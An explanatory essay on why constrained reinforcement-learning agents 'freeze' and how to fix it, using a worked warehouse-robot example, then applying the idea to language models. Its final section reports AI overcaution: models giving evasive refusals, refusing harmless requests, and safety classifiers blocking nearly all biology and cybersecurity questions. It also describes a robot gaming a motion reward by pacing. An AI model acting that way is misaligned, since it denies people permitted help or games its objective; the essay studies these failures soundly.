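Suppose half the robot's trips start at a quiet gate, where waiting costs 0, and half start at a gate with forklifts, where waiting costs 0.08. From either gate, the detour costs 0.1 and the direct route costs 1. The limit is 0.05.

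| | Quiet gate | Forklift gate | Average cost | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One limit on the average | Waits | Takes the detour | 0.05 | 2 |
| The same limit at each gate | Takes the detour on half its trips | Waits | 0.065 | 1 |

With a single limit on average cost, the robot takes all its risks at the forklift gate, where the detour adds only 0.02 to the cost of waiting. Its cost there is twice the limit, but its average across the gates still meets it. With a separate limit at each gate, the robot can meet the limit at the quiet gate but not at the forklift gate, where it freezes. It then has more collisions overall and earns half the return. Separate limits protect people near the quiet gate no better than a single limit does, and protect those near the forklifts only slightly better.

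Ma and colleagues prove that if every starting state is feasible, any policy that meets the limit in each state also meets it on average. The average limit therefore allows at least as many policies, and the best of them earns at least as much return. So another theorem they state, that limits on each state yield at least as much return as a limit on the average, can't be true in general. Their method did earn more reward than earlier ones in experiments, but this must be due to how the methods trained.

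### Reading a multiplier that varies by state

To handle so many limits, Ma and colleagues train a network that outputs a multiplier λ(s) for each state s. Its size indicates the state's position:

- Zero means that the policy meets the limit with room to spare.
- A finite positive value means that the cost is at the limit.
- A value that grows without bound means that no policy meets the limit from there.

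In practice, someone has to choose the cut-off above which a multiplier counts as infinite. In *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2023) interpret multipliers in the same way for highway driving, and they also choose the cut-off themselves.

A cut-off that is too low can label a feasible limit infeasible, as the two gates show. With η = 0.1 and separate multipliers starting at zero, both multipliers rise identically for about 6,700 updates, because the robot takes the same routes from both gates. At λ = 40, the robot at the quiet gate begins to wait on some trips, and that gate's multiplier levels off. The forklift gate's multiplier keeps rising by 0.005 per update and takes another 12,000 updates to reach 100. A cut-off below 40 would have labelled both gates infeasible.

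As with a single multiplier, a large value may also reflect a poor policy. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* stresses that feasibility depends on the state, the constraint and the policy together, so a state where a better policy could meet the constraint may look the same as one where no policy could.

Another approach avoids unbounded growth in the multiplier by not using one. The method in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* learns from recorded data which states are feasible, then trains the policy to raise return in those states and to reduce violations in the others. It met the cost limits on every benchmark task in the evaluation. But the training ignores return in states judged infeasible, so a robot at the forklift gate would still give up a return of 4 to avoid 0.02 collisions.

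Engineers have to decide in advance which constraint violations a self-driving car may accept, because it cannot stop to ask someone while it is moving. Fischer and colleagues let their planner relax its collision constraints, with a penalty, so that it always has a trajectory to follow. They also limit how much credit the learned driving policy gets for being safer than necessary, so that it doesn't become too conservative.

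### Making these multipliers stable

Networks that output multipliers tend to oscillate, as described earlier, and Zhang and colleagues propose two changes. They add a quadratic penalty, which reacts to a violation at once instead of waiting for the multiplier to catch up. They also stop adjusting the network by gradient ascent, because a step in the network's weights can change λ(s) by quite the wrong amount. Instead they compute a target for each sampled state,

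target(s) = max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s))

where F(s) is the violation and ρ the size of the quadratic penalty, and train the network to match it.

On eight simulated tasks with five seeds each, this method gave the best overall balance of return and cost among those compared. Replacing the targets with gradient ascent increased oscillation. The multipliers also made physical sense, because they rose around an obstacle as the robot sped up and needed more room to brake. The older network marked almost everything as dangerous at high speed, which could make an agent trained with its multipliers too cautious everywhere.

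The convergence proof assumes that return and cost have a convenient shape as functions of the policy, and that an optimal multiplier exists. An infeasible state has no optimal multiplier. F(s) stays positive there, so each target for the multiplier is higher than the last.

Giving each state its own relaxation would stop that growth. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) applies this idea to small language models, giving each training example its own multiplier and relaxation. An outlier that cannot meet its limit gets a looser one. The penalty rises with the size of each violation, whereas a rule that the limit must hold for, say, 99% of examples would allow violations of any size in the remaining 1%.

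With h(ξ) = αξ²/2 and α = 1,000, the same idea gets the robot at the forklift gate moving. It takes the detour, and its multiplier settles at 50. The limit at the quiet gate didn't need relaxing, but the quadratic penalty relaxes it too, from 0.05 to 0.09.

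## How can a frozen agent be made to act again?

If a useful policy already meets the limit, the robot can be made to move again without loosening the limit. In logs 3 and 4, the detour was always allowed, but training failed to find it. The multiplier λ was far too high in log 3, while in log 4 it was already zero and the robot lacked practice, so the two cases need different fixes.

The quickest repair for log 3 is to lower λ by hand from 95 to 10, which puts a skilled robot back on the detour as soon as the policy adapts. But this doesn't change the update rule that caused the overshoot, so a few thousand bad crossings could cause another.

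### The PID update

Stooke and colleagues keep the ordinary update's running total of past violations but add two terms that depend only on recent costs. At each update, their algorithm computes:

Δ = J_c − d

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D max(0, J_c − J_prev))

J_prev is the cost at the previous update, and the engineer chooses the three gains K_P, K_I and K_D.

- **The integral term, K_I I,** is the running total. With the other two gains at zero, it gives the ordinary update with step size η = K_I. The algorithm can't do without it, because at the solution the cost is at the limit and steady, so both of the other terms are zero and only this one can hold λ at 6.67.
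- **The proportional term, K_P Δ,** reacts to the current excess. It disappears as soon as the cost is back at the limit, and it lowers λ when the cost is below the limit.
- **The derivative term** raises λ when the cost is rising, even if it is still below the limit. It ignores falling costs.

Under the ordinary update with η = 0.1, the yard robot that responds to λ 100 updates late takes the direct route for 180 updates at a time, at twice the allowed cost. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 10 shortens these stretches to 100 updates, because λ jumps above 6.67 as soon as the robot changes route. But it also raises the peak of λ from 11.67 to 16.67. The proportional term jumps by 9 at each change because the robot switches completely from one route to the other. A neural network usually changes more gradually, which gives the term a better chance to damp the swings.

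PID control is better at preventing an overshoot than at ending one. Suppose the integral term has raised λ to 100 and the robot has frozen. With d = 0.5, the proportional term subtracts 5, so λ falls to 40 after 1,100 updates instead of 1,200. With d = 0.05, it subtracts only 0.5. The derivative term has no effect while the robot stands still, and it briefly raises λ when the robot starts crossing again, because the cost is then rising.

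### Mixed results for PID

Stooke and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, including a four-legged one that had to reach goals among hazards under a cost limit of 50. With a proportional term, most of the oscillation disappeared for K_I above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high for K_I below 0.1. An engineer could therefore choose K_I from a roughly thousandfold range. On a button-pressing task, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

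Other groups have had less success with PID. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and an ordinary multiplier, even after considerable tuning. *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2023) calls PID hard to apply because it is sensitive to its three gains. In that paper's tests on eight tasks, PID earned more reward than the ordinary multiplier on three and less on five. On a task of driving a simulated car to a goal, PID earned 15.5 and the ordinary multiplier 28.1. But PID earned more in all 18 settings that *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports for HASARD, a set of tasks in which agents see only camera images. The benefit seems to depend on the task and on how well the gains suit it.

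The right gains depend on the scale of the rewards, as does the right η in the ordinary update. Stooke and colleagues remove this dependence by rescaling the cost gradient at each update to the length of the reward gradient. With this rescaling, multiplying the rewards by 0.1 or 10 barely changed the course of training on a navigation task.

### Augmented Lagrangians

The augmented Lagrangian method of Lu and colleagues, described earlier, adds a quadratic penalty near the limit. Dai and colleagues use a version in which the effective weight on cost is

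max(0, λ + σ(J_c − d))

where σ sets the strength of the quadratic penalty. This looks like the proportional term of PID, but here the weight also changes during the policy update, as the policy's estimated cost changes. After each policy update, λ takes on the value of this expression, so σ is also its step size.

That step can be much larger than the usual 0.1, because the quadratic penalty lets the robot settle on a mixture of routes instead of switching between them. Suppose the yard robot starts at λ = 0 with σ = 10, and each round of training finds the best policy:

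- The robot goes direct at a cost of 1, so λ rises to 5.
- It then mixes the two routes at a cost of 0.67, and λ rises to 6.67.
- At λ = 6.67 its cost is exactly 0.5, and λ stays where it is.

The ordinary update took 133 steps to get near 6.67 and never settled. The larger step also shortens a freeze. If λ starts at 100 and d = 0.5, λ falls by 5 per update while the robot waits, so a skilled robot moves again after 12 updates instead of 1,200.

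However, Lu and colleagues warn that a quadratic penalty with too large a σ makes the problem ill-conditioned, meaning that small errors have large effects. At σ = 1,000, an error of 0.02 in the estimated cost would change the effective weight by 20. Dai and colleagues start with a modest σ and increase it whenever the violation exceeds 1/σ, but their algorithm never lowers it again.

Among the methods that met the cost limit, the proposed method had the highest return, or tied for it, on seven of the eight tasks. On a task where a point-like robot had to reach a goal, its return was 23.6, compared with 16.2 for the ordinary multiplier and 11.3 for PID. The margin was less convincing on a button task, where the proposed method's return was 8.6 and the ordinary multiplier's was 6.6, both with confidence intervals of more than ±7.

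### Smoothed responses

*Structural Dual Adaptation* removes the running total altogether. After each batch of runs, the algorithm computes a new λ by minimising the following over a fixed range:

τ log E[exp((R − λC)/τ)] + λ(d − J_c) + λ²/(2β)

R and C are the return and cost of a single run, E is the average over runs, and τ and β are settings. The first and last terms make λ change continuously instead of jumping between zero and its maximum as described earlier.

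The next λ is positive exactly when J_c + m > d, where m is an average cost that gives more weight to runs with high returns. If the robot is frozen and has no collisions, both J_c and m are zero, so the next λ is zero however high the last one was. The robot therefore doesn't have to wait for λ to decay gradually before it can move.

This method can discourage policies that are well within the limit. If every run costs the same, m equals J_c and the penalty begins at half the limit. Another drawback is that the size of λ depends on β. If every direct crossing caused exactly one collision, λ would stay at or below 0.15 in the yard with the paper's default of β = 0.1, and the robot would keep taking the direct route. The proof that the method finds the best policy requires β to equal the optimal multiplier divided by m, but an engineer rarely knows the optimal multiplier in advance.

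The experiments are encouraging all the same. In all 18 HASARD settings, the method met the cost limit and had the highest return of any method that did. The middle level of one task, Remedy Rush, has a cost limit of 5:

| Method | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| PID | 32.92 | 5.15 |
| Structural Dual Adaptation | 44.02 | 4.67 |

The fixed-penalty agent looks frozen, although return and cost alone can't prove it. The other two results show that much better policies existed near the same limit. The comparison is not perfectly even, because the baseline results come from an archive and use fewer runs per method.

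With smoothing, the share of updates with costs over the limit fell from 38.7% to 6.7% on an ant-like walking robot, even though λ changed more than ten times as much per update as under the ordinary method.

*CSPO* (2026) keeps the ordinary multiplier λ but adds a temporary correction while the policy is over the limit. The correction is proportional to the violation, and larger where the cost responds only weakly to changes in the policy. Because the correction handles the immediate violation, λ can adapt more slowly. The correction vanishes once the policy is feasible, so it cannot keep a robot frozen, but it also does not lower λ if λ has already overshot.

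### Capping the multiplier

A cap on λ stops an overshoot directly, but the cap must be low enough to prevent freezing and high enough to enforce the cost limit. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple rule for choosing it. Its agents adapt to a new task from the history of their own attempts, without further changes to the network. During deployment, a multiplier makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely. The multiplier rises after a run that exceeds the cost limit and falls after one that stays below it.

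The cap on λ was chosen by running the agents on training tasks with λ fixed at each of eight values from 0.3 to 1,000. It is the largest tested value up to which the average return stays above 75% of its level at λ = 0.

| Task | Cap on λ |
|---|---|
| DarkRoom, finding a hidden goal on a grid | 1 |
| PointGoal, navigation | 30 |
| CarGoal, navigation | 10 |
| HalfCheetah, running | 10 |
| Ant, running | 30 |

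On average, λ peaked at 25% to 46% of the cap. Kwon and colleagues do not claim that their method guarantees agents will stay within the limit. On new tasks, the ant robot still exceeded it in 18% of runs and the half-cheetah in 16%.

Applied to the yard, the rule shows what a cap can give up. With no penalty the robot earns 10, so its return has to stay above 7.5. At λ = 3 it still goes direct and earns 10, while at λ = 10 it takes the detour and earns 4. The cap is therefore 3, at which the robot always goes direct and has twice the allowed number of collisions. A finer sweep would not help, because the best feasible policy earns only 6.67, which is below 75% of the unpenalised return. In general, the rule protects return at the expense of the limit whenever meeting the limit costs more than a quarter of the return. (Kwon and colleagues' agents already take the cost limit into account at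 λ = 0, so their multiplier has less work to do than the yard robot's.)

When waiting is strictly feasible, the multiplier bound from earlier gives a safer cap on λ. At d = 0.5, the cap is 6.67/0.5 = 13.3. No optimal multiplier is larger than this, so the cap cannot rule out the right policy. It also cannot exceed the freezing threshold, because the frontier is concave and therefore steepest at the idle policy. The engineer has to estimate the best feasible return, which is 6.67 in the yard, but even an estimate of 10 gives a cap of 20, well below the threshold of 40. At d = 0.05, the cap is also 40, so any overestimate would allow λ high enough to freeze the robot.

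With PID, the engineer should cap the running total as well as λ. Otherwise the total keeps growing after λ reaches its cap, and holds λ there long after the collisions have stopped. No cap in this range would keep a robot as clumsy as the earlier learner from freezing, since that learner freezes at λ = 2.5.

### Starting from a competent policy

A robot that is trapped by lack of skill needs practice, or a starting policy that already has the skill. Kwon and colleagues' data show how much skill alone can do for safety. They collected training data with controllers that drive to a given point or run at a given speed, using the best version of each controller and a weaker one from earlier in training. The controllers' own training ignored the tasks' costs. Even so, the better versions exceeded the cost limit less often:

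| Task | Weaker controller | Best controller |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 25.8% of runs | 11.5% |
| CarGoal | 33.4% | 12.7% |
| HalfCheetah | 25.6% | 12.3% |
| Ant | 12.5% | 7.3% |

An agent that learns to move well first may therefore need a much smaller penalty later, but it has to learn the behaviour it will need under the limit. Suppose the yard robot trains without a limit and learns only the direct route, so its detours are still clumsy. When the engineer switches on the limit of 0.5, λ rises to 10, at which going direct and waiting both score zero. A clumsy detour scores −6 at that penalty, so the robot never practises it. It ends up going direct on half its trips and waiting on the rest, for a return of 5 instead of 6.67. Starting from recorded or scripted detours would avoid this.

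This may be one reason why restarting from an unconstrained policy helped on only some of the tasks that Tomilin and colleagues tried.

### Tightening the limit gradually

An engineer without a competent policy can begin with a loose limit and lower it as the robot improves. With the direct route closed, the clumsy robot has 0.8 collisions per attempted detour. At d = 0.05, the multiplier lets it cross on only one update in 16. At d = 0.8, it can cross every time. If it needs 10,000 crossings to become skilled, the loose limit allows them in 10,000 trips, while the tight one could require up to 160,000. The robot has the same number of collisions while learning under either limit, since that depends only on how many times it crosses and how skilled it is at each crossing. The collisions come sooner with the loose limit, which hardly matters in simulation but could matter a great deal in a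 real yard.

The engineer should lower the cost limit as the robot improves, rather than on a fixed schedule. If they lower it to 0.05 while the robot is still clumsy, the robot goes back to crossing once in 16 updates.

In *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a car-like robot to get out of dead ends, and made the dead ends narrower once it reached the goal in 60% of runs. Their code can also start training with recorded runs. The trained robot escaped from 72% of dead ends it had not seen before, compared with 37% for the best of three conventional planners. But they didn't train a robot without the gradual narrowing or the recorded runs, so we can't tell how much either contributed. They also varied the width of the passages rather than a cost limit.

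The walking robots described earlier are better evidence, because they learned to walk while their penalties grew to full size. However, those projects raised a penalty weight rather than lowering a cost limit, so the case for lowering a limit in stages rests mostly on the similarity between the two methods.

### Requiring success

An idle policy can meet every cost limit because none of them requires the agent to do its task. Roy and colleagues saw this problem in an agent that had to reach a goal in a video game arena under five constraints. The agent had to look at a marker at least 90% of the time and could be off the ground at most 40% of the time. It could stand in lava, break a speed limit and run low on energy for at most 1% of the time each.

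When Roy and colleagues imposed any one of these constraints alone, the agent met it and reached the goal. With all five together, it met every constraint but failed the task, even after 10 million training steps. Because they normalise the multipliers, the reward had little weight while the agent was looking for a feasible policy. Once it found one, it was hard to move away from that policy without breaking a constraint. They describe the result as an overly conservative policy but do not say whether the agent stood still.

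They then added a sixth constraint requiring the agent to reach its goal in 99% of runs. The agent learned to reach the goal and met all the other constraints by the end of training. The multiplier on failures made up for the low weight on reward and pushed the agent through policies that broke some limits before it reached a better one.

But raising the weight on success doesn't help an agent that never reaches the goal, because it never receives that reward. The ordinary reward includes small amounts for getting closer to the goal, so Roy and colleagues also tried raising its weight to match the success multiplier whenever the multiplier was larger. With this change, which they call a bootstrap constraint, the agent learned much faster. The method also worked in a much larger game world with four constraints and a required success rate of 80%, although training there took up to 50 million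 steps.

In the yard, a success requirement gives the clumsy robot far more practice. With the direct route closed and d = 0.5, the robot crosses on 5/8 of updates if the collision multiplier is the only one. Suppose it must also deliver on 90% of trips, and a second multiplier, with the same step size, penalises failures. This multiplier rises quickly whenever the robot waits, so the robot crosses on about 95% of updates. Until its skill improves, the extra crossings cause more collisions during training and raise its cost to about 0.76, well over the limit.

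### When the success requirement is too high

At d = 0.05, even a skilled robot can deliver on at most half its trips, so no policy is feasible if the owner requires 60%.

Without the requirement, a robot that never left the gate would meet the collision limit, and its log could look like a success. Adding the requirement makes the problem visible in the log. With a step size of 0.1 for both multipliers, a skilled robot ends up delivering on 59.9% of trips at a cost of 0.0599, about 20% over the collision limit. Both multipliers keep rising, but slowly. The collision multiplier gains only about 10 in 10,000 updates, so the excess cost is easier to spot.

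More training will not solve this problem, so the owner and the insurer have to choose among the responses described earlier for an infeasible limit. An engineer can detect the problem before training by testing the two limits together.

### Rewarding motion

A robot rewarded for moving may move without doing its job, though such a reward seems the most direct way to end a freeze. Suppose the yard robot earns 0.1 for every step on which it moves, and a run lasts up to 200 steps but ends on delivery. The 20-step direct route earns 12 and the 50-step detour earns 9, before any collision penalty. Pacing back and forth at the gate for all 200 steps earns 20, more than either route, even though the robot delivers nothing.

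Xiong and colleagues include such a reward to discourage freezing. At each step, their robot earns a reward equal to its speed plus its turning rate, and a smaller amount for moving towards the exit. Reaching the exit earns 500, while a collision loses 100 and a crash loses 500. At full speed with its wheels fully turned, the robot would earn about 4.6 per step for motion alone, or roughly 2,300 over a 500-step run, more than four times the reward for reaching the exit. Their discount factor of 0.99 reduces this total to about 455, still close to the exit reward.

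The trained robot evidently did not just drive in circles, since its successful escapes took 68 steps on average. The narrow walls and the collision penalty probably made circling unattractive. The same reward could easily produce circling in an open yard. Xiong and colleagues did not test the robot without the motion reward, so their results do not show whether that reward prevented freezing.

A reward for progress is safer. Roy and colleagues' agent receives a small reward when it moves closer to the goal and a small penalty when it moves away, so a robot that paces back and forth gains almost nothing. This reward can also mislead the agent if the only safe route starts by leading away from the goal. If the yard's detour began this way, the robot would be penalized for its first steps, which are the ones the reward is most meant to encourage.

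| Cause of the freeze | Remedy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| λ overshoots because the policy responds late | PID update | Three gains to tune; little help once the robot is frozen |
| λ overshoots and falls too slowly | Augmented Lagrangian | Too large a quadratic penalty magnifies errors |
| λ still reflects old violations | A new λ from each batch of runs | Penalties below the limit; λ may be too small to enforce it |
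| λ rises far above its useful range | Cap on λ | A cap that is too low leaves the limit unmet |
| The robot is too clumsy for crossing to pay | Competent starting policy | The policy may be skilled only at unsafe behaviour |
| The limit leaves too little room for practice | Gradual tightening | More collisions early on; freezing if the limit tightens too fast |
| The robot can meet every limit without doing its job | Required success rate | The limits may become impossible to meet together |
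| The first movements earn too little | Reward for motion or progress | Pointless movement, or avoidance of routes that lead away at first |

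## Do language models freeze by refusing too much?

A language model can avoid nearly all harmful output by refusing every request. If its training scores refusals as harmless, refusing corresponds to the idle policy, with helpfulness as the reward and harmfulness as the cost. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a fundamental tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, because a model can be harmless by refusing to help. The yard robot comparison explains part of what happens in training, but models also refuse too much for reasons unrelated to a penalty.

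### Evasive answers at Anthropic

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to score well with a *preference model*, a second network that predicts which of two replies people would choose. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that many of the team's early models gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

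They blame training that over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. A reply like "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good harmlessness score, and a model only has to recognise harmful requests to use it, which is easier than learning to be helpful. Their data collection made this worse because crowdworkers picked the *more harmful* of two replies, which showed what to avoid but not how to reply well to a harmful request. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

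None of this shows that a smaller penalty would have helped. Bai and colleagues varied a weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10, but only when training the preference models. The heavier weight cut accuracy on helpfulness comparisons by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion. These figures don't measure how often an assistant refuses.

Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, attributed the evasiveness to crowdworkers rewarding evasive replies to harmful inputs. Their method has a model criticise and rewrite its own replies according to a short list of principles, then trains it on the rewritten replies. The second stage uses reinforcement learning, with AI judgments of harmlessness and human judgments of helpfulness. The resulting assistant still refuses harmful requests but explains its objections.

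*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) compares two assistants whose preference models differed only in whether they had learned from helpfulness data. The assistant trained without that data became somewhat evasive after about step 250, and the other did not. The paper hypothesizes, but does not prove, that the missing data caused the evasiveness. This explanation fits the case of the robot that gets no reward for its task, so any penalty is enough to freeze it.

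### Safe RLHF, step by step

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, treat harmlessness as a constraint. Their method has four steps:

1. Crowdworkers label each reply safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then rank pairs of replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a refusal ranks lower on helpfulness, higher on harmlessness, and counts as safe.
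2. A *reward model* learns the helpfulness rankings. A *cost model* learns the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, and gives harmful replies a positive score C and harmless ones a negative score. The predicted probability that a reply is harmful is 1/(1 + e^(−C)).
3. Ideally C would be at most zero for every reply to every prompt. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they limit the average cost instead. The limit d was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two.
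4. A primal-dual method then trains the language model and adjusts the multiplier λ.

The multiplier update works on the logarithm of λ, with a step size α:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(J_c − d)

A long freeze is less likely here than in the yard, because refusals have negative costs, which allow λ to fall. The robot's λ could never fall, because its limit was zero. The language model's λ also falls fast from a high value. With α = 0.01 and an average cost one unit below the limit, it drops from 100 to below 10 in eight updates. Unlike the clumsy robot, the language model also starts this training with a useful skill, since it can already answer questions. A further penalty keeps it close to its starting point.

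Three rounds of training reduced the share of harmful replies by Alpaca-7B, a small open model, from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also found the final model more helpful, by 364 points on the Elo scale, which is computed from pairwise comparisons. The constraint evidently didn't make the model refuse everything, though neither measure counts refusals of harmless requests.

### What the fixed weights show

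Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed penalty weights and had GPT-4 compare the models' replies with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 5, 10 and 100 pushed harmlessness too far at the expense of helpfulness, and weights of 0.01 and 0.5 did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the adjusted multiplier.

This experiment did vary the penalty, and it supports the claim that a heavy penalty makes a model less helpful. It is weaker evidence about over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, because many of the evaluation prompts were about harmful subjects, and a model that rightly refuses to help a criminal also scores lower on helpfulness. Separating the two effects would require counting refusals of harmless prompts at each penalty weight.

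### One limit for many kinds of request

A language model can answer one request and refuse the next, unlike a robot at the gate, which faces the same choice on every trip. Suppose the yard's owner installs a chatbot that receives three requests equally often. Any answer has a reward of 4, and a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −4.

| Request | Cost of answering | Weight above which refusing scores higher |
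|---|---|---|
| Directions to the loading bay | −4 | None |
| Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix | −2 | 2 |
| How to break in at night | 6 | 0.4 |

The last column gives the freezing threshold for each request. With any fixed weight between 0.4 and 2, the chatbot behaves well and refuses only the burglar. Above 2 it refuses the cleaner too, but no weight makes it refuse to give directions. A model that can tell requests apart therefore freezes on some subjects but not others.

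A limit on average cost is harder to set. Answering everything has an average cost of (−4 − 2 + 6)/3 = 0, so a limit of 0 lets the chatbot help every burglar. A limit of −4 forces it to refuse the cleaner. The right limit is −3.33, but only for this mix of requests. If requests for directions rise to 80% of the total and the other two types fall to 10% each, the same limit lets the chatbot help with 47% of break-ins, because the extra harmless answers lower the average. In this example, a fixed weight works better than a limit, unlike in the robot example.

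Researchers know that limiting the average cost is a compromise. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) calls it a relaxation of the real goal, which is to limit the cost of the outputs themselves. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists successors to Safe RLHF that replace the average limit, one with a high-confidence guarantee and another with a constraint on the whole distribution of costs. But *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps the average, arguing that a limit on the worst possible reply would make training brittle. It replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average is over the limit. Its tests of different penalty weights show that a reasonable weight keeps safety high, but they don't establish whether the model still answers harmless requests.

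### Limiting refusals directly

Hounie and colleagues fine-tune a language model on helpful replies, with one set of constraints for unsafe prompts and another against refusing safe ones. The constraints against refusal are similar to the required success rate that got Roy and colleagues' video game agent to its goal.

This method is only as good as its measure of refusal, which counts a reply as a refusal if it begins with one of a few set phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". That suits older models. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 72% of the 144 refusals that GPT-4o gave without any reason were identical. Newer models vary their wording more and give reasons, so a list of phrases will miss more of their refusals.

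Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, use separate rewards instead of a constraint. Their model earns a reward for a safe final answer on harmful prompts, and only for a helpful one on harmless prompts. They mix the two kinds of prompt so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. They also reward it for considering harmful interpretations in its reasoning, which is meant to help it tell dangerous requests from ones that only sound dangerous. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model had the best balance of safety and over-refusal among the open models of its size and class that they compared.

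An earlier version of the training spread the reward for harmful reasoning over the entire reply. The model became less helpful on harmless prompts, and its answers to harmful prompts were no safer than under the final method. Helpfulness can therefore fall even when the penalty for harm does not increase.

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model with 70 million parameters using a multiplier confined to a fixed range, and tests whether the combined objective converges. The objective could converge just as well if the model refused harmless requests, so a convergence test can't detect excessive refusal.

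### How often do current models over-refuse?

Language models rarely freeze by refusing too much on ordinary text requests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public test suites and found that the classic over-refusal suites are close to saturated, so they now reveal little about differences between models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives results for harmful and harmless prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The first figure in each cell is for the model without instructions from the developer, and the second is for the claude.ai website, where a system prompt adds safety instructions.

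| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0%, 0.34% | 94.67%, 99.53% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09%, 0.47% | 96.34%, 98.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59%, 1.54% | 96.67%, 99.20% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01%, 0.59% | 96.94%, 99.54% |

A model that refused everything would score 100% in both columns, so a reader who looked only at the right-hand column would think it safer than every model in the table.

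The system prompt increased both safety and over-refusal in all four models. It changes only the text that the model reads, so the trade-off can shift without retraining or a larger multiplier. The trade-off is also better in some models than in others. On the website, Fable 5.1 was safer than Sonnet 5 and refused fewer harmless requests.

These low rates don't include refusals by the separate classifiers that screen conversations in the finished product. When Fable 5 launched in June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that its safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. A less capable model answered the affected queries. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on outside tests of Fable 5, one testing firm saw this happen on about 8% of its tasks. Another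 firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The product would therefore seem frozen to a biologist, even though most other users would hardly notice. Finding out whether the model or the filter is refusing requires measuring each separately, as it does for a robot behind a safety filter.

Over-refusal rates are also much higher for some models that take spoken requests. *AOR-Bench* (2026) reports averages of 66.20% for Gemini-2.5 and 48.80% for Qwen3-Omni. The rate fell in every model when the test added a written description of the background. The models had refused partly because they lacked context, which a smaller penalty in training would not have supplied.

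### Refusals that no multiplier caused

Over-refusal also appears in models trained without reinforcement learning. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) studies it in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example replies and there is no cost limit or multiplier to overshoot. The paper defines over-refusal as refusing a benign query that sounds harmful. For instance, if most of the training examples that mention killing end in a refusal, a model may learn to refuse a programmer who asks how to kill a stuck process. Adding examples that answer harmless questions containing the same words would address that directly.

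Kim and Kumar describe the same spread of refusals from harmful prompts to harmless ones. In their training, refusing a harmless prompt earns no credit for safety, so any such refusals must come from the starting model or carry over from the harmful prompts. The yard robot with one shared setting for quiet and busy mornings had a similar problem. An engineer who sees only the refusals can't tell whether they spread from harmful prompts or result from a heavy penalty, and should vary the penalty before blaming it.

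### When refusing does harm

A refusal can leave someone worse off. In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 declined to give a dose for injecting a drug but explained how to inject more safely. The deliberately strict grading flagged many such replies for their procedural detail, even when they discouraged drug use. A flat refusal would have passed, but it might have left a user who injected anyway in more danger. A classifier that blocks defensive security work can also do harm by leaving software unpatched.

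A cost model trained on labeled replies will not count such harm unless the labelers consider what happens after a refusal. In the chatbot example, a cleaner who gets no answer may mix the wrong products. If the cost model scored that refusal at −1 instead of −4, answering would have the higher reward and the lower cost, so no penalty weight could make the chatbot refuse. The same was true of the robot in the yard where waiting was more dangerous than the detour.
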